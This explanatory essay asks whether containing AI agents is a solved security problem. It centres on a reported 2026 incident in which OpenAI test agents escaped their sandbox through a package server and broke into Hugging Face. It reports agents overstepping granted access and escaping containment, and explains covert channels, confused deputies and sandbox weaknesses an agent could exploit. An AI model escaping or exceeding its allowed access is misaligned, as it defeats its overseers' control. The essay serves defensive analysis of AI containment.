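# Is containing advanced AI a solved security problem or a new one?

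## What is being contained, and three meanings of "solved"

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can affect, whatever the system tries to do. Its methods come from computer security, where engineers have long had to run programs they do not trust. Whether those methods are enough became a pressing question in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some security professionals blamed a poorly built test environment. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argued that the incident would have been very different with a properly configured sandbox. Others thought the problem was more fundamental. The columnist Parmy Olson concluded in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows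 AI is getting too hard* that sandboxes become harder to rely on as the systems inside them improve. By the end of September, a cryptographer who tries to avoid working on AI had joined the argument, mainly to assess what others had said, in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026).

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because "solved" can mean that a method exists, that organisations manage to use it, or that it will keep working as AI improves. A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another.

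### An agent that needs packages

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. For example, if a company asks an agent to write a program that turns weather records into maps, the model might produce a command to create a file. Ordinary software around the model passes the command to a computer, which runs it. The software then adds the result, such as a list of files or an error message, to the text the model uses to produce its next command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times, often with nobody approving each command before it runs.

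The computer that runs the agent's commands is its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. Sandboxes are older than agents. In *Application Sandboxing*, Krzyzanowski (2020) mentions running games from unknown developers as a typical use, and says that security researchers run suspicious software in sandboxes to watch what it does. The mapping agent's sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system but shares physical hardware with other simulated computers. A container is a lighter alternative that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. An expert quoted by the technology news site The Stack points out that a successful attack on the shared kernel could expose the host. OpenAI used small virtual machines, each with its own kernel.

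The model itself runs on separate servers with specialised chips, and only its commands reach the virtual machine. So, strictly speaking, the sandbox contains the effects of those commands.

The mapping program needs packages, which are software that other people have published on the internet. A virtual machine with no connection cannot get them. A common compromise is to run a package server inside the company. The virtual machine may connect only to that server, which fetches packages from the internet on request. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes much the same arrangement, with sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach a package service that did.

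Access control means deciding which resources a user or program may use, and enforcing that decision. The rule that the virtual machine may contact only the package server is access control, but an instruction telling the agent to stay off the internet is not, because nothing enforces it. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout makes this point about tests in which developers had told models they were in a simulation while configuration errors left real routes to the internet open. Enforcement also varies in strength. The Coder executive describes a scale for grading sandboxes from 0, no enforcement, to 4, a limit built into the structure. Level 1 is a convention that the program inside can ignore, and level 3 is a restriction that the kernel applies and nobody can reverse afterwards.

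Least privilege is the principle of giving each user or program only the access that its task requires. The mapping agent needs to read packages, but it doesn't need to store files on the package server, change the server's settings or hold an administrator's password. The server, likewise, should be able to contact only the few known package collections it needs. The principle is hard to apply because somebody has to know in advance what the task requires, and companies use agents largely for tasks whose steps they have not worked out. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, also distinguishes reaching a resource, which the sandbox controls, from having authority over it, which determines what the agent may do once it gets there.

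How strict these controls need to be depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, with what abilities, and what must be protected. If the company is worried only about mistakes, such as the agent deleting the wrong files, a virtual machine and a backup are probably enough. If it is worried about outsiders who publish malicious packages, it has to inspect what comes through the server. If the agent itself might try to escape, the company needs much stronger controls, because the attacker starts inside the sandbox with a command line that the company provided. People who disagree about whether a sandbox was adequate often have different threat models in mind, and sometimes neither side has written one down.

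Even a carefully configured package server may contain a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The company cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know about, so it has to limit the harm that any single flaw can do. Defence in depth means using several controls so that the failure of one does not cause a breach.

The arithmetic of defence in depth depends on controls failing independently. Suppose the route through the package server has two controls, a filter on the requests the server accepts and a limit on the addresses it will contact, and each fails in one run out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, both controls fail together in 0.01 × 0.01, or one run in ten thousand. If the same server software enforces both, one flaw in that software can defeat the pair, and they may fail together as often as one run in a hundred. The strength of the virtual machine doesn't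 affect these figures, since an agent that gets out through the package server never has to break the virtual machine.

The bluntest control is an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. In the mapping example, staff would copy the packages onto a disk and carry them in. The model's servers would have to be behind the air gap along with the virtual machine, because they constantly exchange commands and results. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at a unit of the security company Sophos, says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that a test like OpenAI's should run in a fully air-gapped environment. Olson thinks an air gap would almost certainly have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and notes that governments and defence organisations already run sensitive computing this way. She also calls it expensive and inconvenient,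 because researchers cannot easily get what they need during a test and everything slows down.

### Alignment and stolen weights are separate problems

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, whereas containment limits what the system can do. Suppose the package server goes down halfway through the mapping job. An aligned agent reports that it cannot finish. A misaligned one may try to get the package another way, and good containment ensures that the attempt fails. A developer wants both, partly because each compensates for defects in the other. OpenAI's changes after July included both stricter alignment requirements for its models and more isolated sandboxes with less internet access.

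*How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, better safeguards and training have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the agent's abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that level of access is now routine there. If expected harm is likelihood multiplied by damage, halving the likelihood while tripling the damage raises expected harm by 50%. Alignment mostly reduces the likelihood of failure. Containment is the main way to limit the damage, and it is supposed to hold even when alignment has failed.

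Protecting model weights is another separate task. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The attacker is usually an outsider or an employee trying to take them from the company's storage. The mapping agent's weights never enter its virtual machine, so the agent could do damage through the package server even if the company guarded the weights perfectly. Standards for one task do not carry over to the other. The Coder executive points out that the five security levels for model weights set out by RAND, an American research institute, cover theft but not whether an agent's sandbox holds. The two tasks overlap when an escaped agent reaches the machines that store the weights.

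### Three senses of "solved"

A problem can be solved in three senses. It is solved in principle when a method exists that works under stated assumptions. It is solved in practice when competent organisations routinely achieve the result at acceptable cost. It is solved durably when the solution keeps working as the thing it guards against grows more capable, which for containment is the contained system itself.

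Bridge building is solved in the first two senses, and the third hardly arises. Engineers estimate the loads, calculate the stresses and add a margin of safety. Ordinary firms and public authorities do this every day, and collapses are rare. Traffic gets heavier, but slowly and measurably, and neither traffic nor wind is directed at the structure's weak points.

Encryption does face an opponent who searches, and a cipher can be solved in two of the three senses but not the third. The one-time pad combines each bit of a message m with one bit of a random key k to give the ciphertext c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ flips a message bit wherever the key has a 1. The key is as long as the message and must be used only once. For any ciphertext c and any message m′ of the same length, exactly one key, c ⊕ m′, turns one into the other. All keys are equally likely, so an eavesdropper who sees c learns nothing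 about which message the sender wrote. The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. The proof holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so the one-time pad is solved in principle, and the solution is durable. In practice it is unworkable for most purposes, because someone has to deliver a secret key as long as all the traffic it will protect. Soviet agencies in the 1940s issued some key pages twice, and American codebreakers read part of their messages as a result.

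The Data Encryption Standard, which the United States adopted in 1977, had the opposite profile. Banks used it routinely and cheaply. But its key had only 56 bits, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days by trying possible keys. The cipher had solved the problem in practice for about two decades, and it stopped doing so because attackers' equipment improved, though the cipher itself had not changed.

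Cryptographers responded with longer keys. Trying every key of n bits takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the user. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the search by 2⁷², roughly 5 × 10²¹. Longer keys protect against faster conventional computers but not against a new method of attack. For example, the discovery in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key ciphers led American standards authorities to publish replacements in 2024.

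Containing the mapping agent looks closest to solved in the first sense. If the virtual machine and the model's servers are cut off from every outside network, the agent cannot break into another company during the job. But the stated assumptions include that nothing the agent produces does harm after it leaves the virtual machine. That assumption is stronger than it looks, because the job is to produce a program that will run on other machines. Olson mentions research on coding tools, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in which trusted software outside the sandbox ran code the agent had written, without the agent breaking the sandbox directly.

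The second sense depends on money and habit as much as engineering. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who says that more aggressive sandboxing might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network on site. A defence ministry might accept that, but a company running thousands of coding agents for customers probably would not, and Anthropic argues that the losses from leaving capable agents undeployed have grown large. Even if Pilling is entirely right that an air gap was the appropriate environment, it doesn't follow that AI developers have a solution they can use every day.

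Early evidence on durability is not encouraging, at least for ordinary virtual machines. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier 2026) relays the account of an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits. He expected OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, and seeing how often it did removed his remaining doubts. He attributes the escapes to the attack surface, meaning all the points where code inside can interact with software outside, and notes that even running the machine with a display adds to it. His finding concerns off-the-shelf products, and a purpose-built sandbox with fewer features might do much better. But sandbox design has no obvious equivalent of key length in cryptography, a setting that a developer can easily raise to stay ahead of a more capable agent. Fixing one flaw does not necessarily make the next one much harder to find.

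Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that protections must "remain effective as agents' capabilities grow". Such lasting containment is hard to test because the future agents don't exist yet, and past success is informative only if the company would have noticed a failure. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If that is right, a year in which the mapping agent never visibly left its virtual machine is modest evidence that the company can contain this agent, and weaker evidence that it can contain a successor.

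## What computer security already knows about confining programs

In the early 1970s the United States Air Force had a problem much like the mapping company's. It wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but many of them wrote their own programs, and any of them might be working for someone else. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusion that existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run any program he liked. An agent with a command line has the same kind of access. The panel called the problem "neither hopeless nor solved". Meanwhile the Air Force was paying for separate computers and clearing every user to the highest level, and the panel thought its plan might cut the cost of running classified systems by 20 to 40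 percent.

### The reference monitor

The panel built its answer around the reference monitor, a component that checks every access. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up whether the user behind that program has permission for that kind of use. Engineers can write the permissions as an access matrix, with a row for everything that acts and a column for everything it might act on. A small one for the mapping job might look like this:

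| | Project files | Stored packages | List of permitted addresses | Outside package collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | read | none | none |
| Package server | none | read, write | read | read |
| Administrator | read | read, write | read, write | none |

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) sets three requirements for the mechanism that enforces the matrix. It must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson equates the third requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct, and describes the mechanism's purpose as the "containment of programs in execution".

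In the mapping example, a short filter on the host machine could restrict the virtual machine to contacting only the package server. The filter sits outside the virtual machine, all the traffic passes through it, and an engineer could read all of its code in an afternoon. The package server enforces the rest of the matrix, including the list of permitted addresses, but it is a large general-purpose program that handles files from strangers, so it seems unlikely to meet the third requirement. The matrix also does not cover indirect access. The agent has no entry under outside collections, but it can ask the server to fetch from them. The server could therefore become a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone not entitled to it.

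The computers of 1972 did badly by this standard. Anderson's example was a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the machine suspended that check for most of the operating system's own work, so many accesses bypassed the monitor. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into the system. The panel thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism. The Linux kernel, which Linux containers share with their host, now has tens of millions of lines of code, though most are device drivers and other code that a given machine never loads.

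The panel was sceptical of break-in teams as evidence. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but a team that fails has shown only that it failed, and the security of the system remains unknown. (At the time, Anderson noted, no known team had failed.)

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a grading scheme for commercial products, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It grades a product's trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. In the mapping example, this includes the processor, the software that runs the virtual machines, the filter and the package server, but not the agent. The department wanted the base to be as simple as possible because confidence in it falls as the code grows. Products with security added afterwards could earn only the lower grades,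 because their base extended over most of the system and only testing could support the claim. In division C, one step above failure, that testing could be as light as two testers, twenty hours at the machine and five attacks designed by the team.

### Design principles for a package server

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that security courses still teach. One is least privilege, and several of the others apply directly to the package server.

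Economy of mechanism means keeping the design simple enough to check. A general-purpose package server accepts uploads, runs searches and offers an administration page, and each feature adds code that a hostile request might reach. A relay that only hands out approved files would do the job with far less code.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless somebody has granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Blocking every address that the company has not listed for the package server also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a developer complains the same day if the administrator forgets to permit a useful address. If the company instead allowed every address except those it had forbidden, nobody would complain about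 a dangerous one that the administrator missed.

Complete mediation, the same rule as Anderson's second requirement, means checking every access every time. A server that approves a package once and stores that decision may keep serving the package after the company has withdrawn approval.

Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users. If a thousand agents use one package server, a single flaw in that server exposes a thousand jobs, and one agent can also use the server to leave something for another.

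Psychological acceptability is the principle that most affects whether containment works in practice. It requires a control to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. If it takes three days to get a new package approved, engineers will ask for an exception, and exceptions tend to become permanent.

Following all eight principles does not guarantee security. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because someone has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They worried that focusing on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat could create false confidence in the whole system. They also thought that controls offer little protection if they prevent mistakes but a user can deliberately bypass them. An instruction to stay off the internet would be one such control.

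### Lampson's confinement problem

A reference monitor controls what a program may access, but the program may still be able to leak data using only the access it is allowed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program written by someone else. The customer wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

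Lampson started from the view that engineers already knew "well enough" how to keep an untrusted program away from data it had no permission to use. A year earlier, Anderson had found no commercial system that did this. They may both have been right, because Lampson was talking about known methods and Anderson about products on sale.

Lampson listed the ways he could think of for the service to leak data, from the obvious to the very indirect. It could store the data and return it when its owner next called it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could open and close a file in a pattern, which another program could detect by trying to use the file. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its work, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, while another program measured the effect on the machine's speed.

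Butler Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that one program can change and another can read, including whether a file is open. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using a service, are meant to carry some information out, but the service can abuse them to carry more. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the machine's load, were never meant to carry information at all.

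The mapping agent's package requests are a legitimate channel. If the agent may request any of 1,024 packages, each request can carry up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to anyone who can see it, and the access rules permit every request.

Lampson's simplest rule for stopping leaks is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considered this sufficient but "quite impractical", because requests to the operating system count as calls. A second rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if that program is either trusted or also confined. Under this rule, the mapping company would have to either include the package server in its trusted computing base or confine it too.

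The remaining channels need masking, which means the customer decides what goes into them and the operating system enforces the decision. The company could choose the packages before the job begins and load them all at once. The requests would then reveal nothing about what the agent found in the weather records, but the agent couldn't get another package if it turned out to need one halfway through. Masking the load on the machine might mean slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity, and Lampson conceded that the overhead could be high.

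Designers also have to find every channel before they can block them all. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system, and he assumed his own list was complete only for the sake of argument.

His note does not address a different harm, that the service may not do what it promised. He saw no general technical solution to that other than certifying the program, though he thought the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. Such evidence is less help to the mapping company, because a hidden fault in the finished program might not show for months.

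### Why the Orange Book tolerated covert channels

Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, to mean any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The Department of Defense distinguished covert storage channels from covert timing channels. Lampson's pattern of open and closed files would be a storage channel. In a timing channel, one program affects how quickly the system responds to another.

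A covert channel can be very faint and still work. Suppose a confined program makes the machine slightly busier to signal a 1 and slightly quieter to signal a 0, and an observer reads each signal correctly only 51% of the time. If p is the probability of misreading a signal, information theory gives the capacity of the channel as

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per signal.

With p = 0.49, the capacity C is about 0.00029 bits per signal, so it takes roughly 3,500 signals to convey one reliable bit. At a thousand signals a second, the channel carries 0.29 bits per second, enough to pass a 256-bit encryption key in about fifteen minutes. The capacity is zero only when p is exactly 0.5. Lampson had already made the same point without the formula, writing that coding can make the channel reliable given any nonzero effect on the system, however small.

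Eliminating such channels altogether would mean removing every measurable effect that one program has on another, which is very difficult on a shared computer. The Department of Defense said that some slow channels were deeply ingrained in system designs, and that narrowing a channel often slowed the machine for legitimate users. So it set thresholds based on speed. It considered a channel faster than 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and a system that leaked that fast hardly deserved to be called secure. It considered channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also said that, where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect and deal with a serious leak.

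What these rates mean in practice depends on the size of the secret:

| Rate | 256-bit key | Page of 2,000 characters | Terabyte of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 4 hours | 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in ten seconds | 43 minutes | 2 days | 2.5 million years |

The thresholds protect large amounts of data well. They do much less to protect a password or a key, and two copies of an agent trying to coordinate might need only a few bits. The thresholds reflect how much leakage the American military would accept in 1985 to keep its computers usable, so a company with a different threat model would have to choose its own.

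### Noninterference

The Orange Book's main example of a formal security policy was the Bell–LaPadula model, which forbids a program from reading data above its clearance or writing data below it. A system that starts in a secure state and follows these rules at every step provably stays secure. But "secure" here refers only to the reads and writes that the model describes, so a program can leak data through a covert channel without breaking either rule.

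In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition based on what people can observe. User A does not interfere with user B if B sees exactly what B would have seen had A done nothing. Let w be a sequence of commands from both users, let purge(w) be the same sequence with A's commands deleted, and let out(w) be everything B sees when the system runs w. Noninterference requires that

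out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every possible sequence w.

Suppose A and B share a disk with ten free blocks. A saves a three-block file, and B then asks how much space is left. B sees 7. If we delete A's command and run the sequence again, B sees 10. The outputs differ, so A interferes with B, even though B cannot open A's file or learn its name. By choosing whether to save the file, A can send B one bit. We can prevent this by giving each user a fixed allotment of five blocks. B then sees 5 whatever A does, but can no longer use the space that A leaves empty.

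The definition rules out even channels that nobody has listed, which Lampson's approach could not guarantee. It has two limitations that matter for agents. First, it covers only what the designer includes in B's view. If the mathematical model has no clock, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak information through timing. Second, useful systems usually need some interference. The mapping agent is supposed to affect the package server by asking for packages, so a realistic policy has to make an exception for those requests, and the theorem then gives no protection against misuse of the exception.

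### A kernel with a proof

For decades, Anderson's third requirement, a mechanism small enough to prove correct, was only a goal for general-purpose kernels. The best-known kernel to meet it is seL4, a microkernel, which keeps only the few functions that need full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it with less privilege. This left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

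*seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does only what its formal specification allows. Under the proof's assumptions, no program's requests can crash the kernel or make it write outside the memory it should be using. The work uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16.

The seL4 kernel took about two person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods. The team estimated that a second, similar kernel would take about six. At that rate per line, a million lines of code would take roughly 700 person-years, even if the difficulty grew only in proportion to the length. Even a new feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify. These figures are from 2009, and proof tools have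 improved since.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the kernel's startup code and the hardware were all correct. Later work made the assumption about the compiler unnecessary for some processors. In 2013 a group that included members of the original team proved a form of noninterference for suitably configured systems, but the proof did not cover timing channels.

The proof covers only the kernel, not the programs that run on it. If the mapping company ran its package server on seL4, the kernel would reliably keep the server's memory separate from everything else. But a flaw in the server could still let the agent use whatever network access the company had given the server.

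### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of weaknesses in most of the fast processors then in use, including those made by Intel, AMD and Arm's licensees. To save time, these processors guess which instructions will come next and carry them out early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work left traces in the cache, a small fast memory inside the processor. A program could sometimes detect these traces by measuring time, though programmers had assumed that discarded work left nothing for another program to observe. The program could then infer data it had no permission to read, even when the software holding the data was correct by every ordinary standard.

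The seL4 theorem remained true, but it concerned what the kernel's code computes on an idealised processor, which had no timing to measure. On a real chip, a program might still use timing to learn things the kernel was supposed to keep from it.

Anderson's panel assumed, among other things, that hardware worked properly, and judged that hardware faults generally had little effect on security. The processors affected by Spectre were not faulty in that sense, since they worked as designed. Lampson's last example, a leak through the machine's performance, was closer to Spectre. But the confined program in his example is written to send the information, whereas Spectre could cause leaks from software that was not written to send anything.

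When a company runs an agent on shared hardware, the agent may be able to read data from other virtual machines, because virtual machines on one processor may use the same cache. Spectre let attackers read data but not change it, though an agent that read an administrator's password could then use it to make changes. Processor and software makers issued fixes, some of which slowed machines down, and researchers kept finding related weaknesses for years. Putting each agent on its own physical machine prevents it from reading other virtual machines' data this way, but gives up much of the cost saving that made virtual machines attractive.

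The mapping company could draw on fifty years of results to build a strong sandbox, for example by running a verified kernel on a dedicated machine with the packages loaded in advance and no network connection. The guarantee would cover a small mechanism that rarely changes, as long as the listed assumptions held. It would not cover a package server that gets new features every month, or what happens when somebody runs the finished mapping program elsewhere. It is harder to say whether similar proofs can cover the software that surrounds an agent.

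None of these results depends on the confined program being friendly or unintelligent. Lampson wanted confinement to stop "an arbitrary program" from leaking data. The seL4 proof covers every sequence of requests, including ones that no human attacker would think of. Greater capability therefore doesn't help an agent defeat the proved mechanism while the proof's assumptions hold. But a more capable agent may be much better than its predecessors at finding a false assumption. Spectre, for example, went unnoticed in commercial processors for years while many capable people were looking for flaws.

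## The case that standard practice is enough

Spectre did not stop banks and hospitals from sharing computers. Engineers worked around it and carried on. Many security professionals expect the containment of AI to go the same way. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI system is software, and it acts only through channels that its operators provide.
2. Engineers know how to mediate those channels reliably, which means checking and limiting what passes through each one.
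3. The known containment failures happened because operators did not apply that knowledge.

On this view, a developer that wants to contain an agent needs competent staff, a budget and the discipline to follow its own rules, but no new science.

### Who makes the argument

Dan Guido, founder of the security firm Trail of Bits, told TechCrunch that the July breach was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to carry out cyberattacks in order to measure their full abilities. In IANS's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Risk* (2026), Jake Williams, who is on the security advisory firm's faculty, blamed insufficient isolation, a marketing ploy or both. He told Forbes by email that he strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI had not yet published its technical report, which came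 out in late August. Rafe Pilling of Sophos, who wanted an air gap, told IT Brew that the sandbox was "insufficient for the model", which leaves open that it might have held a weaker model.

TechCrunch's other sources were also critical. According to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the TechCrunch article, the researcher Martin Boone called the breach a human error that should never have happened, and the consultant Daniel Card thought OpenAI had put too little effort into isolating the test. Origo adds that such criticism is easier in hindsight. Marius Horatau, a security engineer who drew on the technical report, reached the same verdict in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). OpenAI had isolated the agents but let all of them reach one shared component with network access, which he calls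 plain bad design.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that removing the models' refusals may have been necessary for the test, but argues that OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls, such as strict network isolation, separate credentials and automatic termination when an agent crossed a boundary. Recorded Future hedges on premise 2, however, by adding that agents exploit familiar weaknesses at a speed and scale that existing controls may not withstand.

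In her Lawfare essay *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, Klonick (2026) bases a legal argument on premise 3. The models escaped, she writes, "because someone left the door open". She sees the problem as ordinary firms cutting corners, whereas a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful. She therefore wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of containment and security standards for internal testing, and to make firms liable for harm to third parties.

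The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest version of the argument before the breach, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They point to methods from other fields, including fail-safes, monitoring and least privilege, and expect companies to adopt them partly because a poorly controlled system is a bad product. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Capability may keep growing, but people decide how much power to give the system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reached a similar position after July. The Alliance considers it hopeless to predict everything a model might try, and recommends a boundary "enforced by something outside the model itself".

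The July breach challenges the distinction between capability and power. Nobody at OpenAI gave the agents access to the internet. They had access to a package server and used their skill to gain much more. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting the agents use the package server already gave them power, and that doing so was careless. That reply depends on operators being able to tell in advance how much power a given channel gives a skilled agent.

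Many of these people have a commercial interest in calling the breach an ordinary security failure, because their companies sell the remedy. Trail of Bits reviews software for flaws, Sophos sells security products, and Recorded Future sells threat intelligence. Klonick points out that AI developers have the opposite incentive, because a model that hacks its way out of a sandbox sounds impressive. Commercial interest can't fully explain the diagnosis, though, since several academics with no security products to sell made it too. Deirdre Mulligan, who studies security and AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Conger, in *Autonomous Threat*, that OpenAI apparently "did not adequately create a sandbox". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told IT Brew that OpenAI was "maybe a little sloppy".

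### Where the premises are loose

Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks, because its truth depends on what counts as providing a channel. Spectre is a counterexample if only the channels that operators intend count. The premise is true if a channel is anything the hardware and software make possible, but then premise 2 requires engineers to mediate channels they may not know about. In July the agents used the channel that OpenAI had deliberately provided, a package service in what the company called a "highly isolated environment" (quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*). That service turned out to allow far more than installing packages.

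Premise 3 is ambiguous in a similar way, because whether OpenAI failed to apply existing knowledge depends on the standard used. Boone and Horatau apply the stricter standard of people who run hostile code for a living, and by that standard OpenAI did fail. But running an internal package server is common, and a typical software company with OpenAI's arrangement would probably have considered itself careful. Judged by what competent companies normally do, OpenAI had applied a good deal of existing knowledge, and a breach still happened.

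Premise 3 also risks becoming true by definition. According to Klonick, Williams remarked that when one man says the model escaped the sandbox, another hears an admission that you built the sandbox wrong. If every escape proves that somebody built the sandbox wrong, no escape can count against the premise. A fair test needs a standard that existed before the failure. Pilling's air gap meets that requirement, since defence organisations have used air gaps for decades. OpenAI's plan of action also gives the premise some support, because much of it consists of network protections, confined execution, defence in depth and security testing. But the plan also includes changes to model training and monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which are not standard security practice.

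A verified kernel such as seL4 satisfies premise 2 for one small component, but nearly all sandboxes in use contain much more unverified code. The best available evidence on those sandboxes is the record of older technologies that have contained hostile programs for years.

### Hypervisors

A hypervisor is the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines and keeps them apart. Amazon has rented out virtual machines since 2006, and anyone with a payment card can run almost any program on one, often on the same hardware as other customers. The potential attackers include criminals, intelligence agencies and researchers looking for rewards. Since 2024 Google has offered $250,000 for a complete escape from a virtual machine running on KVM, the open-source hypervisor behind its cloud.

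The largest cloud providers run strangers' code all day, yet there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal breaking through one of their hypervisors to reach another customer. That is a very good record, although researchers and attackers do find flaws. In 2014 Amazon restarted just under a tenth of its rented machines to fix a flaw in Xen, the hypervisor it then used, before the Xen developers published the details. In March 2025 Broadcom fixed flaws in its VMware products that attackers were already using to get from a virtual machine to its host. Later that year researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed that they could read another virtual machine's data on Google's cloud by combining processor weaknesses that the industry had supposedly dealt with.

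Cloud isolation fails more often in the services around the hypervisor than in the hypervisor itself. In 2021 researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that they could take over other customers' containers in one of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft had been running container software that was almost five years old and had a publicly known flaw. A similar but smaller failure occurred in July, when the agents entered the account of a customer of Modal, which rents out computing for AI. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* relays Modal's explanation that its platform was not breached and that the customer had left an entry point open to the internet. Modal has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it fits the pattern of failures outside the hypervisor.

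The cloud's security record is relevant to AI in one respect, since a cloud provider has to assume that any customer may run any code, and an AI developer should assume the same about an agent. But the hypervisor is meant to protect the provider and its other customers. Rented machines usually have internet access, and the hypervisor has not failed if one of them attacks a company elsewhere. The Stack reported that, by OpenAI's early account, the design of its sandboxes was not the problem in July either. The cloud's success is therefore strong evidence about the hypervisor but very little evidence about the package server.

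An absence of known breaches is also hard to turn into a failure rate. If N independent attempts to escape have all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N at the usual 95% confidence level, because (1 − 3/N)ᴺ is close to 0.05. N should count only serious attempts, and most cloud customers have never made one. If 1,000 serious attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still be 0.3%, and a developer that ran 10,000 determined agents a year might then see as many as 30 escapes. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows N, and the companies may not know it either, since a skilled attacker might leave no trace.

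### Sandboxes sold for AI agents

Few companies running agents have anything like Amazon's engineering. Many use products designed for code that an AI model has written. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five of them, each built on a different engine, the component that does the isolating. Their threat model is a single operator who runs untrusted code on its own machines, which is close to the mapping company's position. They excluded attacks between cloud customers and leaks through processor hardware. They also counted the security flaws published for each engine in the 24 months to May 2026:

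| Engine | How it isolates code | Published flaws | Possible escapes to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container that shares the host's kernel | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel that handles most requests itself | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Small virtual machine | 2 | 1 |
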